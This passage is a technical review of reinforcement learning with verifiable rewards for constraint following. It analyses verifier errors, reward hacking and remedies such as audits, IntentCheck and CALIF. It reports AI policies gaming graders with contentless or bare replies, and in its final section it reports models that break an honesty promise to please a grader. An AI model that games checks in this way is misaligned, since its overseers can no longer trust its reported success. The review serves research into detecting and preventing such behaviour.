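| (before training) | | | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning well. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

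False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J, and Rad and colleagues warn developers about them in particular. The formula suggests that this depends on how good the policy already is. At the start of these runs, about 13% of responses were correct. σ was about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so the gap J/σ was more than twice as large with only false negatives. The order reverses once more than half of the responses are correct, so random false negatives should do more damage for a constraint that the policy usually satisfies.

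The prediction that noise doesn't change the end point also assumes that training has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Many training runs include such a penalty, and DPO has one built in. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy however long training lasts, because they weaken the verifier's signal but not the penalty.

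### The same errors in preference pairs

The verifier in the example passes 26% of responses, made up of 18% that satisfy the constraint and 8% that violate it. It fails the other 74%, made up of 72% that violate the constraint and 2% that satisfy it. A labelled pair combines one response that passed with one that failed. The preferred response truly satisfies the constraint with probability 0.18/0.26 = 69%, and the rejected one truly violates it with probability 0.72/0.74 = 97%. Multiplying these gives four kinds of pair:

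| Preferred response | Rejected response | Share of labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies | Violates | 67.4% |
| Violates | Violates | 29.9% |
| Satisfies | Satisfies | 1.9% |
| Violates | Satisfies | 0.8% |

A verifier that judges 90% of responses correctly gets only 67% of the labelled pairs right. But it reverses fewer than 1% of them, and the remaining pairs compare two responses that don't differ on the constraint.

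The signal here also depends on J. The share of sampled pairs labelled correctly minus the share labelled in reverse is 2s(1 − s)J, which is 32% with a perfect verifier and 25.6% with this one. The noisy verifier labels more pairs than the perfect one (38% of those sampled, compared with 32%) because its errors make some equivalent responses look different.

The share of preferred responses that violate the constraint is much higher when the policy rarely satisfies it. If only 2% of responses satisfied the constraint, about 84% of the preferred responses would violate it. Difficult constraints therefore need a verifier with very few false positives, or a warm-up that first raises the policy's success rate.

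### Why random errors cancel and systematic errors add up

Suppose there are 1,000 labelled pairs, and about 300 of them compare two responses that both violate the constraint. Suppose also that half of all responses contain a bulleted list, which is unrelated to the constraint.

If the verifier's errors are random, only the preferred response has a list in about 75 of the 300 pairs, and only the rejected response has one in about 75 others. These two groups push the policy in opposite directions and mostly cancel out, leaving a chance imbalance of about a dozen pairs.

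Now suppose the verifier passes 20% of the violations that contain a list and none of the others. Its overall false-positive rate is still 10%, J is still 0.8, and 67% of the labelled pairs are still right. But the preferred response now has a list in all 300 of the uninformative pairs. In about 167 of them the rejected response has no list, so training on those pairs teaches the policy to write lists, and no uninformative pair has a list only in the rejected response to offset this.

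*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on the prompt and the response, not just on whether the response is correct. Random errors occur at a constant rate during training, but the rate of systematic errors can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them. In the example, the false-positive rate would double to 20% once every response contained a list.

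### Experiments with random errors

The best-known result on noisy rewards comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards of every response to a random share of the problems. With rewards reversed on 40% of problems, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards and about 5% before training. With 50% reversed, J is 0, and training failed, as the theory predicts.

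Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. Its accuracy fell to 0 when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the questions, although J was then 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning. They attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning ability.

The Qwen result may not mean that models tolerate noise in general. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, before the responses grew so long that many hit the length limit. Qwen apparently needed little information from the reward to use what it had learned in pretraining. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. That model could reconstruct 55% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, which suggests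 that it had seen many of them before. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), gains from noisy and random rewards don't carry over to Llama or OLMo models.

Verifier errors did more harm when they were spread across individual responses than when they affected every response to a question (a group). In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite. A likely reason for the result is that GRPO ignores a group in which all responses have the same reward. If all eight responses are correct, reversing the whole group gives eight zeros and no update. Reversing each reward with a 10% chance creates at least one false failure 57% of the time, and GRPO then trains the policy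 against a correct response.

Verifier errors that match the policy's own mistakes are harder to tolerate. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model had given. The average score on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the references replaced and by 9.8 with all of them replaced, and every noise level tested lowered it. In a similar experiment, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the references were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards but did worse on new problems, probably because they had learned the wrong answers.

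### Experiments with systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues added controlled errors to an exact verifier for sums of decimal numbers. Models trained without these errors improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed this improvement.

False negatives did little lasting harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every English response. The false-negative rate started near 1, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

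Systematic false positives were much more harmful. In one experiment, the verifier passed any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it but still did mostly sound arithmetic. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up its output. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training.

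To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues take the responses sampled before training that contain the trigger and average the advantages an exact verifier would give them. Suppose the trigger is code, and 20% of all responses are correct but only 5% of those with code are. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the average advantage of the responses with code is about (0.05 − 0.20)/0.4 = −0.4. Common triggers with negative averages tended to cause collapse, and those with positive averages tended to cause a plateau. Rare triggers with negative averages usually disappeared before they could do damage.

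A verifier's error rate was a poor guide to its effect on training. When one faulty verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, training levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then removed half of that range, so that the verifier accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the results worse, probably because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

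Models can't always exploit errors in real verifiers. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained three families of models on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. They found that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow in any family. But nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated in certain tasks, so the average hid the problems in those tasks.

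### Why accuracy on a fixed test set can mislead

Suppose a verifier passes every response that satisfies the constraint, and the only violations it passes are those with some unusual feature. If 1% of violations have that feature, the false-positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99, so the verifier would look excellent on a test set of the policy's early responses. But a response with the feature always gets a reward of 1, while other responses get 0.2 on average if 20% of them satisfy the constraint, so training makes the feature more common. If every response eventually has it, the false-positive rate is 100% and J is 0.

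In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observed such a change with a real judge. They fine-tuned a small language model to recognize correct mathematical answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected. On a fixed test set, the share of correct answers it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. When they used it to train a policy, the reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's independent assessment of the same responses fell. The policy had learned to produce responses with no real content that the judge accepted. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve its purpose.

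The same model without fine-tuning was not hacked during training, even though it also accepted many contentless responses in a separate test. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If so, a verifier that one policy doesn't hack during training may still be hacked by a stronger one.

Rule-based verifiers can also become less accurate, usually by rejecting more correct answers. In tests by Huang and colleagues, more than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but the verifiers rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solved harder problems and wrote answers in forms the rules didn't cover.

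*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that accepted errors can't be identified from the training record alone. If two situations differ only in which of the accepted responses are correct, the verifier returns the same verdicts in both, so training produces the same rewards, updates and logs. No monitor that sees only this record can tell the situations apart, and no adjustment based on it can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct responses.

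The reward can therefore rise while the policy gets worse. If the pass rate rises from 26% to 50% while the share of violations among passing responses rises from 31% to 70%, the reward nearly doubles, but the share of responses that satisfy the constraint falls from 18% to 15%. Moya and colleagues also show how this can reinforce itself, because the more accepted errors the policy produces, the more they contribute to each update.

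### Matching the remedy to the error

**Rechecking rejected answers** can correct false negatives. Huang and colleagues kept every answer that the rules accepted and sent only the rejected ones to a small language model that had not been fine-tuned for checking. The policy's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and training took 25.7% longer. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check. But rechecking can only change rejections to acceptances, so it can add false positives and never removes any. The fine-tuned judge that the policy learned to exploit also rechecked rejected answers.

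**Noise correction** suits random errors with known rates. It usually replaces the reward r with (r − a)/J. With a = b = 0.1, a pass becomes 1.125 and a failure becomes −0.125. A response that satisfies the constraints then receives 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 on average, and one that violates them receives 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. GRPO's normalization would cancel this rescaling, so developers have to apply the correction afterwards.

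El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) instead assumes a noise level and reweights the advantages based on that level. In one run that assumed 10% noise, accuracy reached 54% within 50 steps, while ordinary GRPO levelled off at 51–52%.

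If the error rates are the same for every prompt, correcting for them does little more than make the updates larger. It can't remove a systematic error, because in the earlier example it strengthens the push towards lists as much as the push towards satisfying the constraint. Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even though the correction used the true error rates.

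**Several verifiers** can reduce either kind of error, depending on how the developer combines them. The table assumes that each verifier has a = b = 0.1, that their errors are independent, and that 20% of responses satisfy the constraint.

| Rule for passing a response | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Correctly labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 67% |
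| Either of two passes it | 19% | 1% | 0.80 | 56% |
| Both of two pass it | 1% | 19% | 0.80 | 91% |
| At least two of three pass it | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.94 | 89% |

Requiring two passes does not change J but makes the labels on the pairs much more accurate, so J alone is not enough to choose a verifier for preference training.

Language-model judges are much less independent than these figures assume. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Adding a different kind of check, such as a code-based one, should help more than adding another judge, but it prevents exploitation only if no single trick fools both verifiers.

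One way to reduce exploitable false positives is to use a judge that is harder to fool. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with a judge that outputs its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. Another option is to train the judge to reject responses that have fooled it. According to Gupta and Joshi, this prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives in one set of experiments, but a new search still found responses that fooled the retrained judges.

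**A trusted check during training** works against errors nobody anticipated. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact verifier every tenth step was enough to reduce a plateau to a delay, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger. It learned to combine the trigger with correct answers, so the faulty verifier accepted every response and the policy learned only from the steps that used the exact one.

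Moya and colleagues instead audit some of the accepted responses to check whether they are correct. They use the resulting labels to adjust the updates so that accepted errors become less likely and correct responses more likely. In their language-model experiment, the verifier's reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the correction reversed this.

Audits can also start before training. Gupta and Joshi report that checking 16 sampled programs per task predicted where weak tests would reward buggy programs. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the undeserved reward.

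### What may differ for constraints

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The algebra applies to any verifier that passes or fails responses, but verifiers that check constraints are likely to make different errors from those that check mathematics or code.

Errors in constraint-checking code are usually systematic, since the same bug affects every response with the same property. They may also be easier to exploit than errors in checking mathematics, because many depend on formatting, which a policy can change without solving anything. For example, before Anand and Chattaraj repaired their title checker, a policy trained with it could have learned to open a code block instead of writing a title.

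Verifier errors can compound when a prompt has several constraints. Suppose a prompt has five constraints, each checked with a = b = 0.1. If the reward is the average of the five verdicts, satisfying one more constraint raises the expected reward 80% as much as it would with a perfect verifier. If the reward is all-or-nothing, a response that satisfies all five constraints passes only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, while one that breaks a single constraint passes 6.6% of the time. The difference is 52 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect verifier, so all-or-nothing rewards need more accurate checks.

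The way a developer combines the scores from code and a judge also changes how verifier errors affect the reward. Peng and colleagues mention multiplying the two scores as an alternative to averaging them. With averaging, a response that wrongly passes the judge but fails the code check still gets a reward of 0.5. Multiplying gives that response zero, but it also gives zero to a good response that either verifier wrongly rejects.

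For soft constraints, the closest evidence comes from training with rubrics. In a medical experiment in the survey, a weak judge credited the policy with meeting more criteria as training progressed, but the share of these newly credited criteria that the policy had not actually met rose from 39% to 65%. This trend did not appear with a strong judge. In another experiment, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases, and policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps.

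These errors are easier to study when code can check the constraint. A developer can train one policy with a judge and another with code, as Dash and colleagues did, and compare the results. Soft constraints have no exact check, so people have to audit some of the responses during training. If they examine 300 randomly chosen passing responses and find no violations, the true share of violations among passing responses is probably below 1%. That estimate applies only to the policy that produced those responses, so they would have to repeat the audit as training continues.

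## When responses satisfy the constraints but do not answer the request

In tests by Yoon and colleagues, a prompt asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for an explanation and required the response to contain exactly five numbers. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". A verifier that passes this reply has made no error, because the reply meets the constraint, but it does not give the explanation the user asked for. Judge models scored it 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the explanation the model wrote without the constraint.

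The reward measures only whether a response satisfies the constraints, but the user also wanted an answer to the request. A more accurate verifier can't fix this, because the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates here are already zero.

### Why a perfect verifier can reward bad answers

A full explanation with exactly five numbers would also score 1, so the reward doesn't directly favour the bare reply. Training can still favour it, because leaving out the explanation is much easier than learning to control how many numbers it contains. Suppose 30% of the policy's full explanations contain exactly five numbers, compared with 95% of its bare replies, and 10% of its samples are bare. The mean reward is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.365. On average, a bare reply scores 0.585 above the mean and a full explanation scores 0.065 below it, so training makes bare replies more common.

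Developers could require at least one word, which would exclude the blank answers that satisfied the extractiveness rule. But no simple rule excludes bare replies in general, because what counts as an answer depends on the request.

This problem also occurs in tasks other than following instructions with constraints. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model must find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR stopped looking for rules and listed the answer for each train instead, which also passed the verifier.

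### What happened to answer quality

In experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues, constraint training raised Tülu 3's IFEval score but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3. AlpacaEval consists of general requests without attached constraints, so the loss extended beyond the kind of prompt used in training.

In one extreme example, the prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted passages and several keywords, including "interview" at least five times. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over.

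Yoon and colleagues looked for the same pattern in frontier models. They ran IFBench prompts with and without the constraints, and three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how well each response answered the request. All the models scored well without constraints. Adding constraints lowered their scores, and the drop was largest for the models that satisfied constraints most often. This is only a correlation across models that developers trained in different ways.

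The Olmo 3 models allow a closer comparison because Ai2 released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested, constraint satisfaction rose and response quality fell. But the training also covered mathematics, programming and chat, so the constraints may not have caused the whole decline.

The best evidence comes from controlled experiments by Yoon and colleagues, who used GRPO to train five models on 95,373 of the prompts that Pyatkin and colleagues released. The models were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and the DPO version of Tülu 3. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average response quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Quality fell for all five models.

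The decline was worst for constraints on individual words, where constraint satisfaction also rose most and responses became much shorter. For example, one prompt asked the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The original model did so in a good short paragraph, but the trained model's entire response was "config".

### How far to trust the quality scores

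"Config" is clearly a bad explanation, but the averages depend on a judge model. GPT-5.6 Sol alone rated the five trained models, and Yoon and colleagues used no human raters. The judge's instructions include depth as a criterion, so it may also mark down short answers that a user would be happy with.

A more serious concern is that the judge receives the request without the constraint. If a user asks for an emoji after every sentence, the judge may penalize the emojis. Some constraints also make a good answer harder to write, so even the best response that satisfies them would score lower than an unconstrained one.

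Yoon and colleagues' results resolve most of this concern. On prompts where the model satisfied the constraint both before and after training, which they examined separately, quality still fell by 1.26 points. The constraint can't explain that drop because it was the same both times. On prompts where the model went from failing to passing, quality fell by 2.05 points, and part of that larger drop may be an unavoidable result of satisfying the constraint.

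Three benchmarks with more specific criteria give similar results, although they also rely on judges. Constraint training improved only 14 of the 45 scores across five models and nine measures. Six of those 14 came from Qwen3-4B with reasoning, so the damage may be smaller for more capable models that reason before answering, but the frontier results suggest that it doesn't disappear.

### Why VerIF found no general loss

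Peng and colleagues reported no such decline after training with VerIF. The supervised version of Tülu 3 rose from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell only from 16.6 to 15.5. Both models improved slightly on MT-Bench, which also tests general answers.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the starting models had different training. Pyatkin and colleagues started from a model that had already been trained on general preferences and had a high AlpacaEval score, which left room for it to fall. Peng and colleagues' version of Tülu 3 hadn't had that training. In their tests, the finished Tülu 3 scored 39.9, so 22.0 is still far below what more conventional training achieved.

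VerIF's constraints also make it harder for bare replies to pass, because most of them are soft and they describe an existing full answer. But soft constraints probably don't prevent such replies entirely. In *IFDECORATOR*'s experiments, removing the model-judged criteria and keeping just the scripts increased reward hacking only slightly.

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench can't show whether a model's answers to prompts with constraints got worse. Peng and colleagues' results show that constraint training doesn't have to damage general ability, but they don't rule out the failure that Yoon and colleagues measured.

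### Adding a reward model

Developers can stop training when general skills start to decline, as Lambert and colleagues did for Tülu 3, but this also stops progress on the constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues instead added a reward model that scores the general quality of each response. If V is the reward from the verifiers and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is:

- V + 1 if V is positive and S is above 7
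- V − 0.5 if V is positive and S is 7 or below
- V if V is zero

They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score.

Suppose each satisfied constraint adds 1 to V. A good answer that satisfies one of two constraints gets 1 + 1 = 2, which is higher than the 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for a bare reply that satisfies both. But a good answer that satisfies neither constraint still gets 0, which is lower than the bare reply's score.

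| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifiers alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifiers and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The reward model prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but the policy kept less than half of its gain on IFEval and about a quarter of its gain on IFBench. Some of this difference may be because the combined run used eight samples per prompt instead of the usual 16.

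The method requires running an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the responses during training. It also reintroduces a learned estimate of general preferences, which constraint checks were meant to replace, and training can exploit the errors in that estimate.

### Asking a judge whether the response answers the request

In early experiments with RLCF, described in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. RLCF therefore adds a "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. The response must directly address the request without off-topic material, and its tone must suit the context.

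The universal requirement's influence depends on the rest of the checklist, because RLCF takes a weighted average of the item scores. In the "dense" example, the other two items had weights of 100 and 75, so the universal requirement would account for 100/275 = 36% of the score. A response that failed it completely could still score 64 out of 100. With nine other items of weight 100, the requirement would account for only 10%.

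Adding the universal requirement takes little extra compute, since RLCF already runs a judge on every checklist item. The trained model improved on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but every checklist in the main experiments included the requirement, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

*IFDECORATOR* makes answering the request a condition for any reward. Its IntentCheck has a judge model work out what the user wants and decide whether the response provides it. The reward is

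R = intent verdict × constraint verdict,

where each verdict is 0 or 1. The constraint verdict is 1 only if the response satisfies every constraint. A bare reply gets 0 if the judge recognizes it, however many constraints it satisfies. To keep this all-or-nothing reward informative, the training set contains only instructions that a model passed in some of its eight attempts, but no more than half.

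To measure reward hacking, *IFDECORATOR* uses "trip wires", which are separate prompts that invite known shortcuts. One prompt asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`. A program counts a hack if the response copies the placeholder `<<title>>` instead of writing a real title. Other programs look for dummy list items, meaningless repetition and copied section markers. Trip wires never affect the reward, so training can't directly teach the policy to avoid them. However, they detect only the shortcuts that somebody anticipated.

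IntentCheck lowered the share of trip-wire prompts that produced a hack (a response that satisfies the constraints without answering the request) from 14.5% to 7.6%. Without it, a model scored 90.0% on IFEval but still hacked frequently, and training with scripts alone led to hack rates as high as 65.7%. Even a 7-billion-parameter judge reduced hacking substantially.

Training a 7-billion-parameter policy took about 35 hours on eight H800 GPUs. The judges, which also checked the soft constraints, ran on eight more GPUs.

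### Keeping the policy close to where it started

A cheaper option is to penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the policy's responses. As in DPO, π stands for the policy and π₀ for its frozen copy. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence,

where a larger β holds the policy closer to the copy.

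The penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. Before this training, Qwen3-1.7B satisfied only 22.2% of the constraints in IFBench prompts. At the highest β that Yoon and colleagues tried, 0.05, response quality stayed at its original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only to 23.0%. With their standard β of 0.001, constraint satisfaction reached 41.4%, but quality fell to 2.16.

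*IFDECORATOR* also reports high hack rates with a KL penalty but no IntentCheck. Adding the penalty to the full system lowered the IFEval score from 83.7 to 82.6.

### CALIF: rewarding likely answers, within limits

Yoon and colleagues' own remedy is CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following). It starts from Bayes' rule, which shows what the verifier's reward leaves out. For a request x, a response y and constraints c,

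p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x).

The left side is the probability of the response given both the request and the constraints. The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response maximizes

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x).

The verifier's reward stands in for log p(c | y, x), which measures whether the response satisfies the constraints. It leaves out log p(y | x), which measures how likely a model would be to give that response to the request without constraints. The response "No. 0 1 2 3 4" has the highest possible value on the first term but a very low value on the second, because a model would almost never give it to the request alone.

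To estimate the missing term, CALIF shows the frozen copy only the request and averages the log-probability it gives to each of the response's T tokens:

ℓ(y) = (1/T) × Σ log π₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens).

Averaging over tokens departs from Bayes' rule and can change which response scores higher. Suppose the frozen copy gives the one-token reply "config" a probability of 0.1%, or a log-probability of −6.9. A 485-token explanation that averages −1.5 per token has a total of −728. The exact formula would score "config" much higher, while the average scores the explanation higher. Bayes' rule motivates CALIF but doesn't fully justify it, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

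Simply adding this likelihood to the reward fails because repeated text is easy to predict and so has a high likelihood. When Yoon and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-1.7B, the average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, responses became highly repetitive, and quality fell to 1.91.

CALIF therefore gives a bonus only within a range. Before training, the policy writes one response to the request with the constraints and one response to the request alone. The frozen copy then scores both as answers to the request alone:

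- The response written with the constraints sets the **lower bound**, ℓ₀. A new response below it may answer the request less well than the policy did before training.
- The response written without them sets the **upper bound**, ℓ₁. A response above it is more predictable than the policy's natural answer, which suggests repetition.

If r is the share of constraints that a response satisfies, its reward is r below the lower bound ℓ₀, r + 0.1 between the bounds, and 0 above the upper bound ℓ₁. A response that satisfies no constraints never gets the 0.1 bonus. If ℓ₀ exceeds ℓ₁, the reward is r up to ℓ₁ and 0 above it.

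In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, the user wants an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The original model's response had an average log-likelihood of −1.25. Suppose that is the lower bound and the upper bound is −0.80, and compare three responses that all satisfy the constraint:

| Response | ℓ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Barely any explanation | −5.05 | 1 |
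| Full explanation | −0.84 | 1.1 |
| Repeated phrases | −0.40 | 0 |

The judge gave 2 out of 10 to the responses from the model trained on the verifier alone (value −5.05) and 7 out of 10 to those from the model trained with CALIF (value −0.84).

Bonuses of 0.1 and even 0.001 preserved quality in the tests, although a bare reply still earns 1. GRPO's normalization probably explains part of this. If every response in a group satisfies the constraints, their rewards differ only by the bonus, so its size hardly matters after normalization.

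### What the bounds contribute, and what CALIF gives up

Yoon and colleagues removed each bound in turn while training Qwen3-1.7B:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average ℓ | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier alone | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier plus likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
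| CALIF without upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, bare replies also get the bonus, and the model ends up much like one trained on the verifier alone. Without the upper bound, responses become longer and more predictable, and quality falls by half a point. The exact position of the bounds matters less. Results were similar when Yoon and colleagues estimated them again from eight responses of each kind, and when they tried a narrower and a wider range.

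Averaged over the five models, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 34.6% and kept quality at 4.6. This 7.6-point gain is less than half of the 18-point gain from training on the verifier alone. But many of the extra successes from verifier-only training would have been of little use to users, because some were responses like "config". A fairer comparison would count only the responses that both satisfy the constraints and answer the request well.

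The benchmarks with more specific criteria come closer to that. CALIF improved 40 of the 45 scores, and 41 were higher than with training on the verifier alone. The four exceptions all measured format, which most resembles the training constraints. On *AdvancedIF*, CALIF raised the share of Tülu 3's responses that met every criterion from 27.7% to 32.9%, while training on the verifier alone raised it to 28.4%.

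CALIF also compares well with a judge. Yoon and colleagues gave the same bonus to responses that Qwen3-30B-A3B rated above its own average. For Tülu 3, this produced slightly better answers than CALIF (5.43 vs. 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.9% vs. 29.8%). The judge had an advantage on quality because it used the same grading instructions as the final evaluation.

The extra compute is modest. Before training, the policy generates two responses per prompt, about 191,000 in all for this dataset. During training, the frozen copy processes each sampled response at most one additional time and, unlike a judge, doesn't have to generate any text.

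CALIF's main weakness is that it uses the starting policy to define a natural answer. If that policy answers a request badly, the bounds will favour similarly bad answers. The lower bound can also be too strict when the policy's reference response does not follow the constraint. For example, a good explanation that never repeats a word may need unusual phrasing, which would put it below a bound set by ordinary prose. Such a response still receives the verifier's reward but misses the bonus, which may be one reason CALIF learns hard constraints more slowly.

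### Whether the habit spreads to other conduct

So far, the harm has been worse answers. Researchers disagree about whether learning to satisfy graders also changes how a model behaves in unrelated situations.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic first taught models about reward hacks through synthetic documents. The models that then discovered such hacks in Anthropic's coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated settings, according to a summary of the experiment by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

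Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced the effect only partly outside Anthropic's environments. Rates of misaligned behaviour were low on all but one evaluation. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model that learned hacks through reinforcement learning alone sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments but didn't become more broadly misaligned.

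How far reward hacking spreads may also depend on the model family. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models extended reward hacking to other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. Four of Yoon and colleagues' five settings used Qwen 3, so their results could understate how far such habits spread in other models.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model acts on what it believes its grader wants. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents that described opposite grader preferences, then compared the copies' behaviour. In one test, a model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

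They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that developed its capabilities without any safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model became more sensitive to the grader during reinforcement learning. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to reward-hack was also much more sensitive than the original model, shifting towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33.

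Constraint training only partly resembles these settings. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' environments, the model cheats on a task, which may teach it that it is the kind of system that cheats. A model that replies "No. 0 1 2 3 4" does part of what the user asked and neglects the rest. The experiments on constraint training measured answer quality and general skills, not deception or sabotage, so they provide no direct evidence that such neglect leads to worse conduct.

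Højmark and colleagues also distinguish reward-seeking from simply behaving in ways that earn reward. By their definition, a model seeks reward only if it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader. A policy can learn to write short replies without representing a verifier at all. But in one of their selected examples, a late o3 checkpoint deliberately ignored a user's request for an odd number when accompanying data revealed a grader that rewarded even ones.

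Their method could test whether constraint training makes a model give bare replies out of habit or because of its beliefs about the grader. One copy of a trained model would learn that graders run only the constraint check, and another that graders read the whole answer. If the first copy gave bare replies much more often, the model would be acting on its beliefs about the grader. If both copies gave them equally often, the model would more likely have learned a habit.
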